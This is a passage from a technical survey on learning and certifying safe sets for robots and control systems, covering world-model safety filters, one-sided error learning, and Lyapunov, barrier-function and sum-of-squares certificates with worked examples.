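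The two sides are equal if one sequence of actions works well enough for every obstacle, as in the doubling system. There, x must start at or below 1 to avoid passing 10, and at or above −1 to avoid passing −10. The intersection is the interval from −1 to 1. This is the maximal safe set, because the action u = −x holds the state still and so respects both limits.

Better learning can't remove this error, since it occurs even when each single-obstacle set is exact. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* tested this with a simulated car and single-obstacle values interpolated from a precise grid. The combined set included false-safe states in every type of multi-obstacle scene. The car also crashed in 1.3% of runs among dead ends (arcs of obstacles too tight for it to turn around in).

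*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports the same limitation in its method for combining obstacles. A model trained on whole scenes avoids it in principle, but its training data must cover the possible combinations of obstacles. Another option is to replace neighbouring obstacles with one large disk that covers them all. This is conservative but blocks any usable gap between them.

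### World models that predict a recovery

Engineers often can't write down the state or dynamics of a robot that works from camera images. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how actions change it. A classifier marks latent states that look like failures, such as a spilled bag of sweets. Reinforcement learning then computes the value function from trajectories generated by the world model, so the robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier.

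Seo and colleagues show how a world model can make wrong predictions outside its training data. They trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe position. A value function trained on such predictions will treat driving into the region as harmless.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Biased Dreams*. They studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking robot. They generated 50-step predictions from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then replayed the same actions in the simulator to measure the error. They also trained five networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

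When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations that were common in the training data. The robot tended to be doing well in those situations, so the model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Berger and colleagues measured rewards rather than safety values, and they describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. But the same drift would make a safety value too high whenever the familiar situations are safe.

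### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. The measure subtracts the randomness that each network predicts on its own, so a noisy but well-known transition doesn't count as unfamiliar. If u is the disagreement and ε the highest acceptable level, the new margin is

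min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement is above ε. The value function then marks as unsafe every state from which the robot can't avoid both.

The team chose ε by measuring disagreement on recordings kept out of training. For a simulated car, it used 500 recordings and set ε so that, with at least 95% probability, disagreement would be below ε in at least 95% of the steps of a new recording of the same kind. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of dangerous transitions that are treated as familiar.

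In one test, the team gave the method 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The learned value function recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%. A detector that used only the predicted latent state, not the action that led to it, recognised 56%. As in Berger and colleagues' experiments, the world model had turned unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking states.

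In another test, a car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed out of the unsafe set and 50 random ones that may have entered it. The team computed the true safe set on a grid and compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the filter from Nakamura and colleagues.

| | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states called safe | 30% | 5% |
| Safe runs, all starting states | 98% | 97% |
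| Safe runs, 181 difficult starting states | 63% | 82% |

The car always started in a truly safe state and followed each method's backup policy. Averaged over about 10,000 starts, LatentSafe looks slightly better, even though its learned safe set includes six times as many unsafe states. But it did worse on the difficult starts, in which the car was heading towards the obstacle. These results matter more than the average because a filter hands control to its backup policy in such situations. Both methods used double Q-learning, which is designed to reduce the bias from taking a maximum but can't correct a world model's false predictions.

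The team then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They trained the filters on 3,000 trajectories and tested each from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
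| UNISafe, noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. The paper says the standard version had the lowest failure rate, but the version that also counted noise as uncertainty had slightly fewer failures. That version also left far more runs unfinished. Two established methods that lower the values of unfamiliar actions did worse than LatentSafe, with failure rates of 33% and 41%.

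When 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower were replayed on the real Jenga robot, UNISafe prevented more collapses than LatentSafe. The paper also describes an extra rule that stops the robot if even the backup action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

### Adapting the filter to observed errors

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. Two methods from 2026 adjust the filter during operation instead, using the errors they observe.

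Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold for switching to the backup policy. Before each action, their filter, ACoFi, estimates the action's safety value. After the next image arrives, it recalculates the value and records the size of any overestimate. It then requires an extra margin based on past overestimates. In the long run, this margin is too small on at most a chosen share of steps, set to 20% in the car experiments.

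In a driving simulation with obstacles, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps in states classified as unsafe. ACoFi reduced this to 20 at its strictest setting. The car reached 0.80 goals per run with ACoFi at that setting, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and 5.92 with no filter. However, the classification came from the learned value function, so an error in that function would affect both the filter and the count of unsafe steps.

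Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, constructed a case in which both UNISafe and ACoFi fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed with each other even though they were wrong. ACoFi compared two values from the same incorrect model and found no overestimate for several steps. The car hit the obstacle with either filter.

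At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the new camera image, and uses past distances to set a radius. It then searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that value. If the model predicts well, the radius shrinks and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

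They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an unmodified world model, their filter had the fewest failures. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under these changes.

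A test on a real arm compared four filters on the task of tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Its 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures. LatentSafe and ACoFi rarely prevented a failure when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, while UNISafe and the new filter often did. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best filter. Because the actions came from recordings, the test could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled here too.

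The method's guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it gives 75% confidence that the prediction error stays within the radius on at least 55% of steps, minus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. It does not directly bound how often the robot fails. It also assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the filter starts overriding actions.

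An adaptive filter also needs to observe an error while there is still time to act on it. The slippery zone changed the car's speed, so the error appeared as soon as the car entered. An overestimate of braking strength doesn't show until the car brakes. If a driver cruises towards the wall, every prediction is correct and the filter's radius shrinks. The error first appears when the filter brakes at the edge of the learned set, where the car can no longer stop in time.

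## When a learner can guarantee that its set contains nothing unsafe

An adaptive filter corrects a learned set only after an error appears, which may be too late. It would be better to learn a set with no false-safe states from the start. To guarantee this, the learner needs an assumption about the states between its samples. It can assume that the safe set has a known type of shape, or that safety changes gradually from state to state.

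The easiest starting point is a static version of the problem, in which each state is either safe or unsafe and the learner only has to return a set of safe states. It does not yet have to keep a system inside that set.

### Learning from safe examples

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the learner a class of candidate sets, one of which is the true set, and two sources of information. The first returns random members of the true set. The second answers membership queries, in which the learner picks a point and finds out whether it belongs to the set. For a safe set, the first source could be a log of safe operation, and the second a solver that computes whether the system can avoid failure from a given state.

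The learner must return a subset of the true set. With high probability, any part it leaves out must account for only a small share of future examples. Valiant named this "one-sided error learning".

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's paper is usually credited with a different model, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC learner sees both safe and unsafe examples and may misclassify either kind, as long as its total error is small. A learner with a total error of 1% could make all of its mistakes just outside the boundary, where a controller that brakes late to save time would encounter them.

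### The closure rule

Each safe example rules out the candidates that do not contain it. The closure rule returns the intersection of the remaining candidates, the states that all of them classify as safe.

The true set is always among the remaining candidates, so their intersection lies inside it and contains no false-safe states. Adding any state x outside the intersection would break this guarantee, because at least one remaining candidate excludes x. That candidate also fits the data, so it could be the true set, and x would then be unsafe. The intersection, or closure, is therefore the largest set that the data can justify, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) also note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*.

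This guarantee holds for any number of examples from any source, as long as they are all truly safe. Only the coverage depends on how the examples were sampled. If a new controller takes the system to unfamiliar states, the closure may reject many safe ones, but it still won't accept an unsafe one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same idea for robots. It classifies a state as guaranteed safe if it is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every such constraint. It leaves all other states undecided.

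### Rectangles

Suppose a chemical reactor is safe when its temperature and pressure each lie between two unknown limits. On a plot of pressure against temperature, the safe set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure of the safe examples is the smallest such rectangle that contains them, so it runs from their lowest to their highest value of each variable.

We can find how many examples the learner needs in order to miss at most 5% of future ones by drawing a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to catch 1.25% of examples. If every strip contains at least one training example, the learned rectangle reaches into all four. Any future example it misses then lies inside the strips, which together catch at most 5%.

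The probability that n examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − 0.0125)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/80). With four strips,

probability that some strip is empty ≤ 4e^(−n/80)

This falls to 1% at n = 80 × ln 400, or about 480. So 480 safe examples are enough for the learned rectangle to miss at most 5% with 99% confidence, and the rectangle never contains an unsafe state.

With six variables there are 12 sides, and the same argument gives about 1,700 examples. The number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of variables, whereas the minimax rates for general smooth boundaries require it to grow exponentially.

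Rectangles suit the closure rule because the intersection of two rectangles is another rectangle (or empty). *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the rule achieves the best possible error bound, up to a constant factor, for every class with this property. Unsafe examples would not help, because the learned rectangle already excludes them all. That rectangle could still be the true safe set, so the learner cannot justify a larger set.

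### Points on a circle

Now suppose the reactor is safe when a weighted sum of temperature and pressure stays below some limit, but the learner knows neither the weights nor the limit. The safe set is a half-plane, meaning everything on one side of a straight line. The closure of the examples is their convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

If all the examples lie on a circle and the whole circle is safe, a learner using the closure rule will reject practically every new example. For any other point on the circle, some line separates it from all the examples, so the learner cannot rule out that it is unsafe. Even with a million examples, the hull touches the circle only at those million points.

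The circle is a worst case. If n examples are spread evenly over a disc, the share of the disc that their hull misses shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), which is the minimax rate for a boundary with limited curvature in two dimensions.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about where examples fall. The learner can draw from a reference distribution, and regions that are rare under it cannot be too common in the real data. Under this assumption, every PAC-learnable class can be learned from safe examples alone. However, the learner may make both kinds of error, so it cannot guarantee a set with no false-safe states.

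### Which classes are learnable

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way. It is 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes and 3 for half-planes. A class is learnable in the PAC model exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Natarajan (1987) and Shvaytser (1990) showed that if a learner has only safe examples and must never label an unsafe state safe, what it can learn depends on the VC dimension of the class's intersection closure, not of the class itself. The intersection closure adds all finite intersections of the candidate sets. Kivinen (1995) worked out how many examples the learner needs. Intersecting rectangles adds no new sets, but intersecting half-planes adds every convex polygon. For any subset of any finite set of points on a circle, some convex polygon contains that subset and excludes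 the other points, so the intersection closure of half-planes has infinite VC dimension and half-planes cannot be learned in this way.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that membership queries make half-planes learnable. Their method starts with the convex hull of the examples. At each corner of the hull, it extends the two adjacent edges and adds a third line to form a triangle around the hull. It queries the triangle's three corners. If all three are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because a half-plane that contains three points also contains the triangle they form.

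At least one triangle must pass. If the true boundary slides towards the hull without turning, it first touches the hull at a corner. The edges from that corner lead away from the boundary, so the learner can extend them without crossing it.

With 100 examples evenly spaced around the circle, the triangle misses parts of at most three of the 100 arcs between neighbouring examples, or at most 3% of the circle. The hull misses the whole circle except the examples themselves. However, one corner of the triangle is almost flat, and the other two can be more than 60 times the circle's radius from its centre. For a reactor, these corners could be temperatures and pressures far beyond anything it was built for. An engineer would have to check them with a solver, and the result would be only as accurate as the reactor model is at those extremes.

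The method also works for half-spaces in any number of dimensions. The number of examples and queries it needs grows only polynomially with the dimension, but its running time does not. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

Queries do not help with every class. Suppose there are infinitely many states, and either all of them are safe or all but one are. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, because no candidate set excludes two states. Until the exception is found, a PAC learner can classify every state as safe, but a learner that may not return any false-safe state can include only the states it has seen or queried, since any other state might be the exception.

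| Possible safe sets | VC dimension | Learnable in the PAC model | Learnable with no false-safe states, from safe examples | The same, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| All states, or all but one | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Half-spaces have the same problem when every state variable is an on/off switch. The states are then the corners of a cube, and a half-space can exclude any one corner while keeping all the others. The learner can query only corners, so it would have to check them one by one, and a system with d switches has 2ᵈ corners.

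Hanneke and colleagues found that, for systems with finitely many states, a class is learnable if and only if, for any collection of safe examples, a series of queries can rule out every candidate that does not contain them all. Each query may depend on the previous answers, and the number of queries must grow only polynomially with the number of switches.

### Requiring a particular shape

The closure often does not belong to the original class. For example, the hull of a few safe points is a polygon, even if the true safe set is a half-plane. Engineers may still want the learned set to have the assumed shape, perhaps because their control software accepts only ellipsoids. In learning theory, a learner that always returns a member of the class is called "proper".

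Requiring the learner to return a set from the class does not affect which classes are learnable in the PAC model. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it does when the learner sees only safe examples, even if the learner may both include unsafe items and leave out safe ones. One of their examples is the class containing {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i}, where i is 3 or more. After seeing 1 and 2, the closure rule returns {1, 2}, which is not in the class, so a proper learner has to add a third number. Ben-David and colleagues choose this number at random from a long list, so that it is unlikely to add much error.

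That keeps the average error small, but the added number is probably a false positive. Natarajan had already shown that if false positives are forbidden, a proper learner exists only for classes closed under intersection. For instance, no half-plane fits inside a polygon, so a proper learner of half-planes could never return a half-plane without risking a false positive.

### Hulls of successful actions and safe drivers

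*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) applies the closure rule to planning software that has to learn when an action is possible. For each action, the algorithm takes the convex hull of the states in which the action has succeeded. If the true requirements are linear inequalities, the states that meet them form a convex set, so the action is possible everywhere in the hull.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to whole driving policies instead of states. It describes each policy by a list of expected totals, which could include the time spent too close to other cars. The safety rules are unknown upper limits on weighted sums of these totals. If two policies stay below every limit, any mixture of them does too, so the hull of the demonstrated policies is safe. The paper also proves that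 no larger set can be guaranteed safe. In a driving simulation, its method learned to drive safely, while methods that tried to infer the drivers' goals often learned unsafe policies.

"Safe" has a weaker meaning here because the limits apply to averages, so a policy that crashes occasionally can still satisfy them. The totals also have to be estimated from a finite number of drives, and the guarantee then allows a small violation of each limit.

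The closure rule gives less protection when the unsafe region is convex, as with a round obstacle. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that the convex hull of points known to be unsafe lies inside such a region. Every state in the hull is therefore unsafe, but states outside it may be unsafe too, so a robot that treated them all as safe would be using an outer approximation of the safe set.

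### When the assumed shape is wrong

If the true set is not in the class, the closure rule can include unsafe states without any sign of error in the data. Suppose an engineer assumes that the safe set of the car driving at a wall is a rectangle in distance and speed. As safe examples from the last 40 metres accumulate, every one fits this assumption, but the error gets worse because the learned rectangle grows towards one that covers 0 to 40 metres and 0 to 20 m/s. A third of that rectangle is unsafe, including the state at 5 metres and 20 m/s, from which the car needs 40 metres to stop.

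A convex hull would work for the car, because the set v² ≤ 10d is convex. It would fail for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, since the hull of the safe positions includes the obstacle.

A single wrong label can also break the guarantee. If the 13-step trial from x = 1.001 in the doubling system counts as a safe example, the learned interval will include unsafe states.

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009), in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, study the case where no candidate fits the data perfectly. Their framework limits false positives to a small chosen rate instead of excluding them. One of their algorithms learns half-spaces under certain natural distributions and avoids both false positives and false negatives by sometimes declining to classify a point.

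### Using known smoothness

The second kind of assumption does not restrict the shape of the safe set. It says that the safety margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance between states, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the margin at state x is m, then the margin at any other state y is at least

m − L × (distance from x to y)

This is nonnegative when y is within m/L of x, so one measurement certifies the ball of radius m/L around x. A learner can use the union of these balls as its inner approximation.

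For the car, an engineer could start 40 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, brake fully and measure the 30 metres left over. The value function is V = d − v²/10. Counting one metre and one metre per second each as one unit of distance, V changes by at most about 4.1 per unit at speeds up to 20 m/s. The engineer can therefore certify a circle of radius 7.3 around the starting state, which includes speeds of up to 17.3 m/s at 40 metres. Braking less hard would leave less distance and give a smaller circle, so an imperfect trial shrinks the certified set without adding unsafe states to it.

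The circles shrink near the boundary. A trial at 40 metres and 19 m/s leaves a margin of only 3.9 metres and certifies a circle of radius 0.95. Covering the set all the way to its edge therefore takes many trials.

The guarantee depends on L. If the engineer had estimated L from tests at up to 5 m/s, the estimate would have been about 1.4, and the first trial would have certified a circle of radius 21. That circle includes 31 m/s at 40 metres, from which the car hits the wall at 24 m/s. Estimates from data tend to be too low, because the steepest change between any two accurately measured states can never exceed the true L. An engineer therefore needs an upper bound from physics or a generous margin added to the estimate. Gaussian-process confidence bounds replace the fixed limit with a statistical one, but they also depend on an assumption about smoothness.

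Some systems have no finite L. For example, a vase may rock back upright after one push but fall after a slightly harder one. Because the outcome jumps, a successful test of the gentler push does not guarantee that the harder one is safe.

### From safe states to an invariant set

Neither approach makes the learned set invariant. Suppose an engineer has three safe examples for the car: standing at the wall, standing 40 metres away, and driving towards it at 10 m/s from 10 metres away. Their hull contains only safe states, but a car that starts from the third state and brakes fully leaves the hull. It is still doing 5 m/s when it is 2.5 metres from the wall, where the hull only includes speeds up to 2.5 m/s.

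The closure rule has the same problem even if every candidate is an invariant set, because the intersection of invariant sets may not be invariant, as with the car between the wall and the truck. Even if the driver knows that only one of the two is real, the conflict remains until the driver knows which one, because a single action has to work for every remaining candidate.

For linear systems, recording whole trajectories solves the first problem. If every recorded trajectory ends at a standstill, and the permitted states and actions both form convex sets, then the convex hull of all the recorded states is invariant. Any state in the hull is a weighted average of recorded states, and applying the same average of their recorded actions leads to the same average of the next recorded states, which is also in the hull. In the car example, adding every state from the braking run would be enough.

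In *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025) use smoothness to find invariant sets for nonlinear systems. They assume a fixed controller, so each state has exactly one next state. The data are pairs of states and next states, and L now limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. If x moves to x⁺ in one step, every state within r of x moves to within Lr of x⁺. A union of balls of radius r around sampled states x is therefore invariant if it contains the ball of radius Lr around each corresponding x⁺.

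The algorithm starts with all permitted states, divides them into square cells and uses the nearest sample to bound where each cell can go:

1. If the landing region is entirely inside the current set, the cell stays.
2. If it is entirely outside, the algorithm removes the cell.
3. If it is partly inside, the algorithm divides the cell into smaller ones and tries again. It removes any undecided cell that is too small to divide.

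The algorithm repeats this until nothing changes. It resembles the shrinking iteration described earlier, but it removes doubtful cells, so the final set is an inner approximation. That set is also invariant, since every remaining cell leads back into it. If the data is too sparse or L is too large, the algorithm returns an empty set. If the supplied L is too small, it can return a set that is not invariant.

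In a test on a linear system with two state variables, the method used 10,000 random samples to find a set with an area of 1.155, which is 97% of the maximal invariant set's area of about 1.19. An earlier version that chose its own sample points recovered over 99% with 11,796 samples. The benefit of choosing the points was clearer on a nonlinear system with an L of 5.7, where the earlier version found an area of 3.47 with 2,178 samples, while the best of ten random data sets with 10,000 samples each gave 3.29.

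A second paper, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025), lets the method choose the actions as well. The method joins the sampled states into a mesh of triangles and learns a barrier function, a type of certificate, that is linear on each triangle. The function must satisfy the safety inequality at every corner by a margin proportional to L, to the size of the triangle and to the function's steepest slope. This margin is large enough to ensure that the inequality also holds at every state between the corners.

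Because of this extra room, the method can find only sets in which the controller can push the system inwards from every point on the edge. This excludes the maximal safe set of the doubling system, from −1 to 1, because the best action at x = 1 only holds the state still. The interval from −0.9 to 0.9 meets the condition, since the controller can move the state from 0.9 to 0.8. With enough samples, the learned set can come close to the maximal one, as it did in a test on a linear system with two state variables.

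Both methods have been tested only in two dimensions. The first paper's worst-case bound is 40,000 evenly placed samples for a square of permitted states with sides of length 2 and a smallest cell size of 0.01. With six state variables, the same formula gives 64 trillion.

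## Computing a certified subset from a model

The methods of Strong and colleagues require samples close enough together to rule out unexpected behavior between them. A model of the dynamics gives the next state for every state and action, so one inequality can cover infinitely many states. The usual procedure is to propose a set and then prove from the model that a controller can keep the system inside it.

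The model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its error has a known bound. If the engineer knows only that the car's brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², the proof has to work for 4, which gives the cautious set v² ≤ 8d.

### Why a verified set can't be too large

Suppose a set S contains no failure states, and an engineer has verified that from every state in S some action leads to a state in S. Then S is a safe set. The maximal safe set is the union of all safe sets, so it contains S.

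The proof works for a box, an ellipsoid or a union of a million boxes, regardless of where the proposal came from. A bad proposal either fails the check or gives a small set, but it can't add a false-safe state.

These guarantees depend on the model. An engineer who believes that the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s² can prove that v² ≤ 12d is invariant under that assumption, but this car's brakes are weaker, so the proof does not apply to it.

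### Level sets of Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function W is a certificate for a system under one fixed policy. It is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

W(next state) < W(x)

A level set contains all states with W at or below some number c. If the inequality holds at every state in the level set except the resting point, the system can't leave, because W would have to rise above c. A level set that also contains no failure states is therefore safe.

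An example with two independent copies of the doubling system shows how such a set loses volume. In each copy, x becomes 2x + u, and u must lie between −1 and 1. The maximal safe set is the square where x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1. The policy is u = −1.1x, cut off at ±1. From any state strictly inside the square, it moves each nonzero variable closer to zero, so W = x₁² + x₂² falls at every step except at the origin.

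The level sets of this W are discs, and the largest disc that fits in the square covers 79% of it. The state (0.9, 0.9) is safe but lies outside this disc, since W is 1.62 there. A level set large enough to include it would also contain (1.2, 0), from which x₁ grows until the system fails.

No other ellipse covers more of the square, and the fraction covered falls quickly with dimension. The largest ellipsoid fills 8% of the maximal safe set with six copies of the system and 0.25% with ten. The larger of |x₁| and |x₂| is a better Lyapunov function for this policy because its level sets are squares, so it can certify everything inside the boundary.

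For most systems nobody knows the right shape in advance. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, proposed learning it. Their W is the squared length of a neural network's output, and they constrain the network's weights so that the output is zero only at the resting point. W is then positive everywhere else, whatever the training does. The algorithm repeats four steps:

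1. Find the largest level set on which W provably decreases.
2. Sample states from a slightly larger level set and simulate the policy from each one.
3. Label a state safe if its simulation ends inside the verified set.
4. Retrain the network so that its level set takes in the states labelled safe, with a penalty wherever W fails to decrease.

For the proof in the first step, the algorithm checks the inequality at grid points, with a margin large enough to cover the states between them. Wrong labels can slow the growth of the set but can't make it unsafe, because the algorithm treats only the verified level set as safe.

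Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables, balanced upright by a fixed linear policy with limited torque. After 18 updates, the verified set covered most of the region from which the policy could recover. An ellipsoid and a level set of a sixth-degree polynomial both covered less, though the polynomial was at a disadvantage because the team had to compute it for a pendulum with unlimited torque. The verified set sometimes shrinks during training, and the method is not guaranteed to reach the full region. Even if it did, the set would contain only the states from which this particular policy recovers.

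A crude error bound can exclude even more of the safe set than a crude shape. *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2017) uses a model that is linear plus an unknown term, which the engineer has measured at some states. The safe set is an ellipsoid that must lie within the permitted states. A linear controller must keep it invariant without exceeding the action limits, and W must not increase anywhere on its edge. This last condition is weaker than the usual one because invariance doesn't require the system to come to rest.

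The paper gives an example with one state variable, x, which changes at the rate x + e(x) + u. Both x and the control u must stay between −2 and 2. The unknown term e(x) is really −x³, so its size never exceeds 8. If the engineer uses only that bound, no set can be certified, because a control of at most 2 can't cancel a push of up to 8. But measuring e(x) at the two ends shows that it pushes x back towards zero. At x = 2 it equals −8, so without control x changes at a rate of −6. At x = −2 the rate is 6, so the whole interval is safe without control.

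In higher dimensions the edge contains infinitely many states, so the method needs dense measurements near it and a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between them. The basic version also assumes noise-free measurements.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is a certificate that leaves the choice of action open. The set consists of the states where h is at least zero, and at each of them some permitted action must satisfy

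rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge, h is zero, so the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition that h must not decrease. Further inside, h may decrease, but more slowly as the edge approaches.

For the car, h = 10d − v² stays constant under full braking, so it satisfies the inequality and certifies the entire maximal safe set. But h has to be found, and a search that misses the best h certifies a smaller set. An engineer who considered only linear rules, for example, might choose "d ≥ 2v and v ≤ 10". This set is invariant, because under full braking d − 2v changes at a rate of 10 − v, which is never negative at the permitted speeds. But within 40 metres of the wall, it covers only 56% of the maximal safe set.

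The choice of α changes when a filter intervenes, but not the set it protects. Suppose the driver holds a steady 20 m/s, so that h falls by 200 per second. At that speed, the edge of the set is 40 metres from the wall. With α(h) = h, the filter starts to brake when h reaches 200, which is 60 metres from the wall. With α(h) = 10h, it starts at 42 metres.

In many systems the rate of change of h is linear in the action, so the filter can quickly find the permitted action closest to the nominal controller's choice. Finding a valid h is much harder. One approach is to restrict the search to polynomials.

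### Polynomial subsolutions

A subsolution is a function U that is no larger than the present margin ℓ and that some action can keep from falling at every state where U is nonnegative. These two conditions ensure that U never overestimates the value function V at those states. If the controller starts at such a state x and keeps choosing such actions, U never drops below U(x), and neither does the margin, which is always at least U. V(x) is the worst margin under the best control, so V(x) ≥ U(x).

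For the car, U = d − v²/8 is a subsolution because it never exceeds d and rises by v/4 per second under full braking. Its nonnegative region is the set v² ≤ 8d.

Korda, Henrion and Jones (2012), in *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems*, showed how a computer can find polynomials of this kind. They consider systems with polynomial dynamics and no control. A starting state is good if the system stays within the permitted region until time T and is then in a chosen target set. The method covers all the bad starting states and keeps what is left. It looks for two polynomials, p(t, x) and w(x), such that:

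- p never increases along a trajectory;
- p is at least zero wherever the system touches the limit of the permitted region, and at every state outside the target at time T;
- w(x) is at least p(0, x) + 1, and never negative.

Take a bad starting state. Its trajectory either touches the limit or misses the target, and at that moment p is at least zero. Since p never increases, it was also at least zero at the start, so w is at least 1 there. Every state with w below 1 must therefore be good. (With the sign reversed, p acts like U, since −p never falls along a trajectory and is never positive at a failure.)

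The computer picks the w with the smallest integral over the permitted region. Since w is at least 1 on every bad state and on every good state the certified subset leaves out, the integral is at least their combined volume. As the integral falls towards the volume of the bad states, the volume of good states left out shrinks to zero.

These inequalities have to hold at infinitely many points. Sum-of-squares programming handles this by requiring each polynomial that must be nonnegative to be a sum of squares, after adjustments that limit the requirement to the relevant region. For example, x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2, so it can't be negative. Finding suitable coefficients is then a semidefinite program, which is convex, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck in a local optimum.

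The loss comes from the limited degree of the polynomials. A low-degree polynomial can't follow a complicated boundary, and some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares. Korda and colleagues proved that the inner approximations converge to the true set in volume as the degree increases, but this doesn't establish what degree is enough in practice. A polynomial of degree 8 in time and two state variables has 165 coefficients, compared with 6,435 for six state variables and 75,582 for ten.

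Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018), in *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, extended the approach to disturbances. The set they approximate contains the states from which the system reaches the target at a fixed time and stays within every limit on the way, whatever the disturbance does. They call their functions super-solutions because these are negative where the system is safe, but the inequalities serve the same purpose. Solving a single semidefinite program gives the polynomial, and under certain assumptions the computed sets converge in volume to the interior of the true one.

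Both convergence results are for a finite horizon. For safety over unlimited time, Xue and colleagues point out that an earlier sum-of-squares method may have no polynomial solution, and that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions have the same problem. An engineer can get a permanent guarantee from a finite-horizon method by choosing a target already known to be a safe set.

Neither method chooses actions. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2013) adds control. It computes an outer approximation, extracts from it a polynomial controller that respects the action limits, and then computes an inner approximation for the system under that controller. Under mild conditions the resulting set is invariant. Any weakness in the controller makes this set smaller, and using a higher polynomial degree for the inner approximation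 can't recover that loss.

Engineers can also train a neural network to act as a subsolution, but training does not guarantee that the inequalities hold, so they still need to check the result.

### Plans that end in a known safe set

Model predictive control can extend a small safe set without a formula for the larger one. The controller needs a safe set that is already known, called the terminal set. It accepts a state if it can find a plan of at most N steps that ends in the terminal set without breaking any limits. The states it accepts form a safe set. After the controller carries out the first action of a plan, the rest of the plan, followed by one more step inside the terminal set, is a valid plan from the next state.

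For the car, the terminal set could be a standstill with the brakes on. If plans can last only one second, the car must be able to stop within a second, so its speed can't exceed 5 m/s. Within 40 metres of the wall, one-second plans cover 37% of the maximal safe set. Two-second plans cover 69%, three-second plans 91%, and four-second plans all of it. A larger terminal set would have a similar effect to a longer plan.

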